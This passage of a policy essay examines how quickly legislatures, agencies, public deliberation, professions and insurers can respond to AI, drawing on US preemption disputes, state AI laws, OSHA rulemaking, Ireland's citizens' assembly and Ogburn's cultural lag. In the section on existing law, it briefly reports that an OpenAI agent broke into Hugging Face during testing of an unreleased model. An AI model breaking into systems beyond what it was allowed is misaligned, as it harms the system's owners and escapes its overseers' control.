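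The hardest dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026). The July 2026 bill instead barred states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. In November Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico,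 reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

Both sides of the debate over federal preemption of state AI rules are defending something valuable. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to remain free to react to new risks, and objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned at the same event that inconsistent state rules would burden small firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Time spent on this argument could lead to a law that both sides accept.

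Delay caused by committee rivalry is harder to defend. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees at once. A single committee on AI could avoid such overlaps, but according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee after the November elections to protect their own jurisdictions. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a new Senate committee.

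The election recess explains little of the delay, despite the comment it attracted, because it kept the House away for only about seven weeks out of 42 months. Democrats also seemed ready to wait, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January, and they went on to win both.

Disagreement therefore accounts for far more of the delay than procedure does, and some of that disagreement was over whether to have a law at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the alarm a hoax. When a majority does not want a law, more time helps only if it changes minds or who holds power, and American elections fall on fixed dates however fast AI develops. The election of a new Congress may not be enough. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation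 In The New Congress* (2026) calls the timing of any law uncertain because the parties will split control of Congress and the presidency.

### The American states

Some states moved faster. California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047 in August 2024, less than seven months after State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by the risks of how they were used.

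Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The extra year allowed time for expert advice and wider consent, but it produced a weaker law. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

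New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, but only from 2028.

SB 53 took effect about 12 months after it was introduced, so a willing legislature can impose disclosure duties within a year. The states offer weaker evidence that strict controls can take effect as quickly, since California dropped the strictest ones and Illinois postponed its audits. The state laws also may not last, because Trahan's office named all three as targets of the July bill's preemption clause, and only her November version would spare the parts that go further than federal law.

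### How long agencies take to write rules

Legislators usually leave the details of a law to an agency. In the United States, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the significant ones, and issues a final version. The comments give the agency information it lacks, and the written answers help the rule survive in court.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. The experts GAO consulted blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding test that judges apply to OSHA's evidence.

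OSHA's rule on silica dust, which scars the lungs of people who breathe it, shows how political disagreement can look like procedural delay. White House officials review major rules before publication. OSHA submitted its draft in February 2011, and the review lasted about two and a half years. Industry groups opposed the rule throughout. The executive order on such reviews sets a normal limit of 90 days, so most of that wait reflected politics.

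Court challenges can add even more time. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, finding that the agency had not justified choosing a ban over milder measures. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still used in the country, until 2024. A defeat like that gives other agencies reason to spend longer on their evidence, and some of the years in GAO's average are spent trying to avoid one.

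Jason and Susan Webb Yackee dispute the idea that procedure has paralysed American agencies. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) analysed rules from all active federal rule-writing agencies between 1983 and 2006, and found that agencies issued many rules and finished most of them fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up at first, but this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time.

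The two findings are compatible. GAO looked at one agency's most important standards and measured from the start of work on each. Yackee and Yackee covered the whole government, where many rules are routine, and measured from proposal to final rule. That leaves out the years an agency may spend before proposing a rule, and the rules it abandons. Their evidence refutes the general claim that agencies cannot act in time. But a first rule on frontier AI would be novel, expensive for powerful companies and likely to be challenged in court, so it resembles OSHA's hard cases more than a routine update.

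The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines look ambitious by comparison, at about one-fourteenth of OSHA's average. A statutory deadline does put pressure on an agency, and Congress would already have decided whether to regulate, a question OSHA often had to fight over itself. But the Commission's late guidance on high-risk systems shows that officials can miss a legal deadline with few consequences for themselves.

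### Where existing law already applies

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of law racing to keep up with technology, which these durations suggest. The image treats law and technology as two things, each at a measurable stage of progress. Most inventions need no legal change, and she gives the electric can opener as an example. Some of the apparent delay is also just the sensible order of events, since nobody needed a law for vehicles on fixed tracks before railways were possible.

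General laws also cover many new tools; fraud laws, for example, apply to fraud committed with a chatbot. Trump made a similar point more bluntly in September 2026, when he wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

Bennett Moses describes four separate problems rather than a single lag. A new activity may need its own rules, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies to it. An old rule may also cover too much or too little, or rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

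No general law makes frontier AI developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and creating that duty takes a special rule. Hacking laws usually require intent, so it is unclear who is guilty when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers on its own. Courts can settle that question without a new statute, but normally only after a break-in.

Even a new rule can be too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns of the most powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased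 model. The bill therefore might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

The FRONTIER Act could have the fourth problem, an outdated assumption, because it relies on the kind of training threshold that Bengio and colleagues call outdated. According to its sponsors' summary, the under secretary could raise the threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so Congress might have to amend the Act to do that.

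Bennett Moses's analysis shows that existing law can cover a new technology before a legislature acts, contrary to the common claim. Criminal law and liability deter some carelessness beforehand, but they apply mainly after harm has happened, which is too late for a catastrophe. Rules that prevent harm, such as compulsory testing or a power to suspend a model, mostly belong to her category of special laws, which have to go through the steps that take years.

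She also doubts that lawmakers can avoid the problem by writing technology-neutral laws. She proposes relying on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date between statutes. If a legislature has already given an agency broad powers, the agency can deal with the next surprise, and the response starts at the sixth of the nine steps.

### What AI has shortened so far

Governments have begun to use AI to write laws and rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help draft and amend legislation with AI. Officials forecast that the system would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The country is a favourable case for fast lawmaking, because its rulers do not need the approval of an elected parliament.

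ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. Getting from an idea to a draft ready for White House review can take months or years, and the department wanted to do it in 30 days.

Most of the later steps have their own time limits. For a significant rule, the first White House review can take 90 days, the public usually gets 60 days to comment, and a review of the final text can take another 90. A major rule then normally takes effect 60 days after publication. Together these periods can total 300 days, ten times the department's target for drafting. The first three alone can take 240 days, so even an agency that drafted instantly would need quicker reviews to meet a 180-day deadline like those in the FRONTIER Act.

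AI could help with some of the rest by sorting comments, comparing drafts of a technical standard or checking a rule for contradictions. It could also lengthen the process. A court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to justify it adequately, so a badly checked draft that saves weeks might later add years of delay.

Drafting bills faster does not make elections come sooner, and it does little to speed up bargaining between opponents. The preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act went through three versions between June and November 2026, and lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal law should override state law.

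## Why public deliberation takes time

Disagreement among citizens, as well as among their representatives, can delay a law, and citizens need time to work through it. Public deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence and one another's reasons before they decide. It happens in parliaments, in town meetings, and in citizens' assemblies, whose organisers pick ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Ireland took 26 months to go from the first meeting of its assembly on abortion to a new statute, although the members discussed abortion on only ten days.

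### What deliberation adds

A poll adds up people's existing opinions, though some respondents form theirs only when they hear the question. Experts know more, but they can't determine from that knowledge how much risk other people should have to bear. For example, engineers may be able to estimate how likely a new model is to help a novice make a biological weapon. But whether a country should delay useful medical research to reduce that risk is partly a question of values, and experts have no special authority over it.

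In a deliberation, participants learn about the subject and hear from people the decision would affect. Some then revise their views. Those who lose the final vote may still accept the result, because they had a chance to argue against it and heard the reasons for it. A poll includes none of these steps, and an expert panel includes them only for the experts.

People can revise their views quickly under good conditions. In September 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought 523 American voters together near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, while a control group that stayed home changed little. But the participants were not making a binding decision, so the experiment could not show whether the losing side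 would have accepted one.

Getting people to accept a decision is harder. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution, Alexander Hamilton observed that people often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it. This is a reason to consult them, but Hamilton added that people who are consulted and then overruled may fight the plan even harder, because their pride is at stake. Consultation therefore needs a recognised end point. Hamilton thought the vote provides one in a legislature, because the decision becomes law and resistance to it is punishable.

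Some parts of public deliberation can happen in parallel. Thousands of people can read the same briefing at once, staff can sort submissions while members meet, and a large assembly can split into small groups. If 90 people each speak for five minutes in one room, they need seven and a half hours. Ten groups of nine can finish in 45 minutes, but each member hears only eight other people instead of 89. Someone still has to report each group's arguments to the others, and the members have to absorb them.

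Each person mostly has to work through the steps of deliberation in order. Nobody can weigh an argument before hearing it, or answer an objection that no one has raised. Adding people or computers does not shorten this sequence, though a clearer explanation can.

### Fast executives and slow legislatures

Hamilton wanted a democracy's executive to act quickly and its legislature to take more time. He argued for a single president because one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. He thought speed in a legislature more often did harm than good. Party quarrels sometimes block useful plans, but they also make members think again and restrain the majority.

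This division of labour works best if the legislature sets the rules before the executive needs them, as it would with the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. If dangerous capabilities arrive before Congress has set those rules, the president has to act without them or not act.

The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government *pro tempore*, meaning that voters can replace the government after a limited period. The losers can accept defeat because they will get another chance. A government needs a term long enough to show results but short enough for voters to keep control. Citizens are short of time too, since most have jobs and families and can follow only a few political questions closely. Catastrophic risk makes defeat harder to accept, because the next government can repeal a bad tax but cannot undo a catastrophe. People who think a policy is dangerous therefore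 have less reason to wait for the next election.

Since around 2000, the American political theorist William Scheuerman and the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa have argued that "social acceleration", the growing speed of technology, the economy and everyday life, is upsetting these arrangements. Rosa argues that faster change gives politicians more decisions to make and less time for each. But he says each decision also needs more time than before, because people agree on less, the future is harder to predict, and the effects of technologies such as nuclear power last longer.

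Scheuerman argues in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) that a fast-changing society favors fast action, which shifts power from the legislature to the executive because the executive can usually act fastest. Leaders also have a motive to exaggerate crises, since urgency excuses them from consulting anyone. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy*, which draws on his work, warns of government by a few ruling-party politicians while parliaments and courts lose influence because they slow decisions down. In AI policy, some of that power would pass to technical experts, since few ministers can judge a safety test themselves.

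The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Scheuerman himself wrote that only systematic research could show whether acceleration had enlarged executive power. Some 20 years later, in a research plan titled *SLOMODEMO proposal*, Kees van Kersbergen still found that social acceleration theory lacked causal and empirical precision. Wars and the growth of the welfare state could explain much of the increase in executive power.

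Scheuerman also came to doubt the contrast between a quick executive and a slow public. A modern executive is a collection of competing departments, and many dictatorships are slow and inefficient. Early theorists thought deliberation had to be slow partly because representatives took a long time to travel and letters could take weeks to arrive. Huge numbers of people can now exchange views at once. Scheuerman left open whether such rapid exchange leads to well-considered judgments.

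In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Saward (2015) objects that the theory leaves out what politicians can do. States sometimes regulate fast processes, such as private investment decisions, and fail to deal with slow ones, such as population ageing and global warming. A mayor can also publicly promise quick action while consulting widely in private. Saward would build useful delays into democratic institutions, including pauses for public comment or pilot projects, citizens' juries, and multi-stage referendums.

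His examples show that speed is not the only obstacle, since governments had decades to respond to climate change and still struggled. That doesn't mean speed is harmless, because there is no obvious reason to expect a government that handles a slow danger badly to handle a fast one better.

Voters sometimes prefer the slower procedure. In March 2000 the Swiss voted down a proposal to speed up popular initiatives, which let citizens force a national vote on a constitutional change.

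### Ireland's assembly on abortion

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave "the unborn" the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. Only a referendum could change that, and many politicians preferred to avoid one. In July 2016 parliament approved a Citizens' Assembly, which took abortion as its first subject. It had a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, and 99 members of the public, whom a polling company recruited to match the population by age, sex, region and social class.

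| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly meets, hears evidence and votes | 15 October 2016 to 23 April 2017 | 6 months |
| Assembly completes its report | to 29 June 2017 | 2 months |
| Parliament takes over, and its committee holds hearings and reports | to 20 December 2017 | 6 months |
| Government and parliament prepare the referendum, and both sides campaign | to 25 May 2018 | 5 months |
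| Courts hear challenges to the result, and the president signs the amendment | to 18 September 2018 | 4 months |
| Parliament passes the statute, and the president signs it | to 20 December 2018 | 3 months |

The assembly spent five weekends on abortion, starting in late November 2016. Members heard doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners on both sides, and recordings of women describing their experiences. Between presentations they talked at small tables with a facilitator. In the final votes, 87% opposed keeping the constitutional clause unchanged, and 64% favoured legal abortion for any reason, most of them only up to a set point in pregnancy. Many politicians thought this went much further than the public would accept.

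A parliamentary committee then held its own hearings and came to similar conclusions. Micheál Martin, the leader of the main opposition party, had opposed any large change to the law, but in January 2018 he told parliament that he had changed his mind. In the referendum that May, 66.4% voted to remove the ban. Abortion services began on 1 January 2019.

The assembly's effect on the result is uncertain. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so relatively few can have learned their position from the assembly. It probably had more effect on politicians, who saw a cross-section of the public support a change they had considered too risky. Irish attitudes had also been changing for a generation. Ireland's 26 months are therefore a fair estimate of how long a careful process takes when the public is largely ready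 for the outcome. Winning over a hostile majority could take much longer.

Critics accused the government of using the assembly to put off a difficult decision, and some ministers may well have welcomed the delay. Even so, an assembly that delays a vote can also make politicians willing to hold it.

### Assemblies elsewhere, and on AI

Many assemblies take longer than Ireland's did over abortion. The OECD collected data on nearly 300 deliberative processes for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). On average, the citizens' assemblies had 90 members and met for almost 19 days over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries, which take on narrower questions, averaged 34 members and met for about four days over five weeks.

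A government with one well-defined question can therefore get a considered public answer in little more than a month, once it has recruited the jury and prepared the evidence. These averages cover only the meetings, not the time a parliament needs to turn recommendations into law. In Ireland, that took longer than the assembly's own work on abortion.

Belgium convened a panel on AI in 2024, during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends between February and April and recommended how Europe should approach AI. This was quick by the OECD's standards, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The panel's non-binding recommendations could inform later policy, but they came too late to shape the Act.

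Meta ran a larger exercise in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In small online groups, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Software managed the speaking turns, so many groups could meet at once without a human moderator in each. This removed one limit on the number of participants, but Meta had chosen the subject and could ignore the results.

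Both exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in a short time. But they are weak evidence that such discussions can change policy quickly, because neither was guaranteed to lead to a binding decision. A government could provide that guarantee by promising in advance to hold a parliamentary vote on the recommendations. This would speed up the response only if the vote followed promptly and the members were given the right question.

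### Whether AI can speed up deliberation

The best-known experiment on this is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public reasoning. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined those predictions to select a winner. Members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the system produced revised versions, and the members judged those too.

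In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and tended to rate the machine's as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population. The revised statements also reflected dissenters' objections while keeping to the majority's position.

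A 56% preference is a modest advantage, but one system can serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators cannot do. The experiment shows that AI can do part of a mediator's job, finding words that a divided group can accept. The participants exchanged written opinions through the machine instead of talking to one another. They heard no witnesses, and the system did not check whether their claims were true. No law depended on the outcome either, so they had little to lose by agreeing, whereas members of the Irish assembly knew that their votes might lead to a referendum.

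People also have to be willing to use such a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Most of them had never tried AI-facilitated deliberation, and a good experience might change their expectations. But if sceptics stay away, an assembly stops resembling the population, and its conclusions carry less weight with the people whose acceptance it needs.

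AI is more clearly useful for handling large numbers of contributions. In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding area what they wanted for the area's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part over about a month, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes on them. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort and summarise the responses. Residents voted on one another's ideas but did not discuss them, so the result was closer to a detailed poll than to a deliberation.

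The Irish timetable gives a rough idea of how much time such tools could save. If AI had prepared the evidence well enough for the assembly to meet on five consecutive weekends, it would have finished about four months sooner. Drafting its report instantly would have saved another two. Saving six of the 26 months gives a p of about 0.23 in the formula for AI-assisted responses, which makes the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. This estimate assumes that members didn't need the weeks between meetings to read, think and talk to other people, which is doubtful. It also leaves out any time that AI might have saved parliament.

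### AI agents as representatives

A more radical proposal would let AI act for citizens when they cannot respond in time. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems in business to operate much faster than human regulators. They give the example of a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a project that displaces large numbers of people before they can respond democratically. They suggest that AI agents with a detailed model of citizens' values could negotiate limits on such a project in real time, without a new poll for each decision.

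The model could take the form of a "moral graph". A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, to find the values behind their first answers. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another makes someone wiser in that situation, and these judgments link the values in the graph. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

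That is encouraging, but the people in the sample had taken part in the process, thought about the question and compared their values with other people's. A representative agent would apply the graph to questions that its contributors had never considered. Edelman and colleagues criticise an earlier approach on related grounds, writing that agents that extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability and assume that those preferences stay the same. They think values are a better guide to new situations, and they want the agents to give reasons that people can check. They still consider it an open question how the agents could remain legitimate at speeds that rule out real-time human oversight.

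Correctly predicting what people would accept is not the same as getting their consent. A bank may know that a customer would agree to a loan, but she owes it nothing until she signs. People whose agents agreed for them would have learned nothing from the debate, and Hamilton's remark suggests that some would resist the result simply because they had no part in it. Predictions might still help officials spot a proposal that most people would reject.

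Elected representatives also act without asking voters every time, but voters choose them, can question them and can remove them at the next election. Citizens could give AI agents a similar mandate by voting to grant them limited powers and keeping the right to overrule them. That would answer part of the objection, but citizens would first have to debate the arrangement, and legislators would have to write it into law.

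## How norms, professions and institutions adjust

A new law has little effect until managers change their routines, insurers set prices, and ordinary people get used to the new arrangement. Ogburn measured one such adjustment in the United States at about half a century.

### Industrial accidents and the old rules of fault

Under the old American rules, a worker hurt on the job had to sue the employer and prove negligence. This worked tolerably well on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few. As machinery spread, employers gained three defences. They owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks by taking the job, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury, or if a fellow worker had caused it. The first such cases date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States.

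Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with an almost automatic payment based on the injury, regardless of fault. Ogburn dated the need for it to the period between 1850 and 1870, when American industry was growing quickly, and its arrival to about 1915. He found no accident statistics for the early years, so he estimated deaths using the 1913 rate of roughly one a year for every thousand men in industrial occupations. The 1870 census recorded about 3.5 million such men, which gave 3,500 deaths that year, and he estimated about 300,000 over the next forty years.

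Some states softened the old rules from 1885 onwards, without much success. New York was one of them, but in the first decade of the twentieth century its liability insurers paid in only about one in eight reported cases.

Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. Injured workers needed the change, but legislators who answered to the whole population had to make it, and reforms of this kind cost richer people money. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and voters needed time to become familiar with the idea. Many people also believed in the principle behind the old rules. *Social Insurance*, an early American book on the subject, discusses the objection that employers should not have to pay for accidents that were not their fault. The old law was based on the assumption that workers would demand higher wages for dangerous jobs and use the extra money to insure themselves.

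No state had a general workers' compensation law in force before 1910. By 1915, 22 states had one, and by 1921, 42 of the 48 did, although courts had struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Most of Ogburn's half-century therefore passed before the reform began, and it then spread in about a decade.

Ogburn allowed that a society with enough foresight might adapt before a technology arrived, and that changes in religion or science could come first. The standard criticism, that he treated technology as the only driver of social change, therefore overstates his position. LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology governs society, from soft determinism, in which technology drives change but people can still influence the outcome, and Ogburn was closer to the soft version. His own dates also count against the hard version. Germany and Austria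 passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, so countries with similar machines adjusted in different decades. Differences in politics and law explain that gap better than the machines do.

Critics also objected to how Ogburn measured the lag. Measuring it requires deciding when a society should have changed, and he relied on his own judgment. If American industry needed compensation laws only from 1885, the lag he put at half a century shrinks to 30 years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea fared, concludes that it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Anyone who says governments are responding late to AI is also judging when they should have started.

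The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* points out that, in Ogburn's theory, when a technology keeps changing, new lags can be expected to appear as old ones close. Compensation laws had decades to catch up with factory machinery, which changed much more slowly than frontier models do.

### Habits and attitudes that settle early

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the country's main social survey dropped the question. Opinion can shift like this because people change their minds or because older people die and younger ones with different views take their place.

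Generational replacement changes norms slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the adult population turns over each year, and that the newcomers are 40 percentage points more likely to support a safety norm than the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.8 points a year, so going from 40% to 60% takes 25 years.

To find out how often adults change their minds for good, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014 it followed three groups of Americans, interviewing each group three times at two-year intervals. The study covered 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to churchgoing. If people change their minds for good between the first and second interviews, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they only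 waver around a settled view, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. The model is

E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, E(y₃) is the predicted third answer, α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ is 0.5 if changes don't last, and moves towards 1 as more of them do.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 measures, about 40%, and very little for most of the others. For example, 2,259 people answered in all three interviews when asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would still have given the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, which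 suggests that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the group, had changed their minds for good. This share was below 1% for most measures and never above 5%.

Lasting change depended on age for 22 measures, and for most of these it was more common among younger adults. Lasting change in general political outlook, for instance, disappeared after age 30.

Gay rights were the clearest exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, in years when President Obama, other Democratic leaders and some Republicans endorsed same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to generational replacement. Adults can apparently change their minds faster than usual when an issue is prominently debated and leaders change sides.

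People's confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the largest lasting changes, because a new president took office during the study. Opinions about AI may shift in the same way, since AI also keeps changing. Confidence in institutions was generally more stable, however, and a regulator needs that confidence for people to accept its decisions.

The study probably understates fast change. It cannot tell careless answers from wavering opinions, and if an event moves everyone's opinion in the same direction at once, as a serious AI disaster could, the constant α absorbs the shift. The study also covers only four years of people's lives. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panel studies and found that people do change lastingly as they age, but only a little compared with the stable differences between people.

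Some norms also need far fewer people to adopt them. A norm against training frontier models without outside testing mostly concerns managers and researchers at a few companies, who could adopt it in months if they agreed. The main obstacle is competition between the companies, which generational replacement would not remove.

### Professions, insurers and organisations

Professionals judge whether work is careful largely by what competent colleagues would do, so they cannot settle on a standard for a new tool until enough of them have used it and seen how it fails. Surveys suggest that people often start using the tool well before then, though such surveys can count occasional use as adoption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals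 rose from 19% to 79% in a single year.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, some lawyers submitted filings that cited court cases it had invented, and the profession reacted quickly. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers in June 2023, seven months after the release, and the American Bar Association published formal guidance in July 2024. Both could rely on duties that lawyers already had, such as honesty towards the court, and the mistakes were easy to find because anyone could look up the missing cases. A laboratory that handles a dangerous model carelessly may have no accident for years, so its staff get much less feedback for developing a standard than lawyers did.

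Training takes longer when the job is new. Someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs to understand both biology and machine learning. A doctorate in either typically takes four to six years. A government that needs such people sooner has to retrain its own staff or recruit from the AI companies it wants to oversee.

Insurers can make firms careful by charging careless ones more, but they need a record of losses to set the price. For rare disasters, that record builds up very slowly. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. A yearly probability of 26% would still produce ten years without a disaster about 5% of the time. A yearly probability of 3% would produce a hundred such years about as often, so even a century without a disaster would not rule it out. Frontier models also change so much that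 losses from older ones are a poor guide to losses from newer ones.

Liability can work quickly where losses are frequent. Once American employers had to pay for injuries, they had a financial reason to prevent them, and "safety first" campaigns spread. In a group of iron and steel plants that made up about a quarter of the industry, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn cautioned that firms had other reasons to protect good workers, so compensation laws probably caused only part of the decline.

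Governments can also create insurance before there is a record of accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. The Act limited what nuclear operators would owe after an accident and put public money behind private insurance. But a cap on liability weakens an operator's financial reason to be careful. An AI company that caused a catastrophe could owe far more than it was worth, so even unlimited liability would deter it only up to the point of bankruptcy.

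Organisations have to hire people, reorganise work and learn from mistakes before they can use or regulate a technology well. Liu points out, for example, that companies need capital, safety certification and redesigned workplaces before they can install robots that run on general AI models. These requirements give institutions some time to adjust, but once the robots are in place, a software update could change what they do across many sites faster than each industry's agencies can respond.

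### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Societies can adapt to a dangerous AI capability even if they cannot stop its spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain of events that leads to harm. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Safeguards inside models and limits on their release act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the other three:

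- Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or more costly.
- Defence makes it less likely that harmful use causes an initial harm.
- Remedy reduces the wider effects after the initial harm.

Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as AI gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, a government that relied on controlling developers would have to watch more of them, including smaller ones. Staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model, can give people more time to adapt before smaller developers can build similar models.

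Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a country's power grid. The measures below come from Bernardi and colleagues' example of attacks on critical infrastructure, and the last column shows why each measure would take time.

| Stage | Possible measures | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Detecting intruders early; prosecuting attackers across borders | Governments have to agree on evidence and extradition |
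| Defence | Using AI to find and repair software flaws; sharing warnings | Utilities have to test each repair and find a safe moment to install it |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Hospitals have to buy equipment, and crews have to practise |

AI can do some of this work very quickly, but that may not shorten the whole process much. Suppose engineers take a month to find a flaw, and the utility can install the repair only during its yearly maintenance shutdown. The average wait for the shutdown is six months, so the whole process takes about seven. AI that found the flaw in an hour would save only about a month. The utility would save more time by scheduling extra shutdowns, though each one could interrupt the supply.

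An early start helps more. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI that could find software flaws, which is a head start in the timing model. A head start works best when people can foresee the danger and the repairs would be useful even if the forecast were wrong, as repairs to old software usually would be.

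Adaptation also has to be continuous. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three repeated steps: assessing the risks, choosing responses, and putting them into effect while measuring the results. They call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. Knowing about a harm is not enough to ensure a quick response. For example, it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

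The framework fits recoverable disasters better than the worst ones. A country can restart its grid and compensate the victims of an attack, but after a lasting loss of human control, people may no longer have the power to repair the damage. One proposed remedy for harmful AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove them from important positions, which works only if the agencies can still enforce their orders. Protection against such a catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence, which have to be in place beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and do not claim they would be sufficient.

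### How quickly governments take up AI

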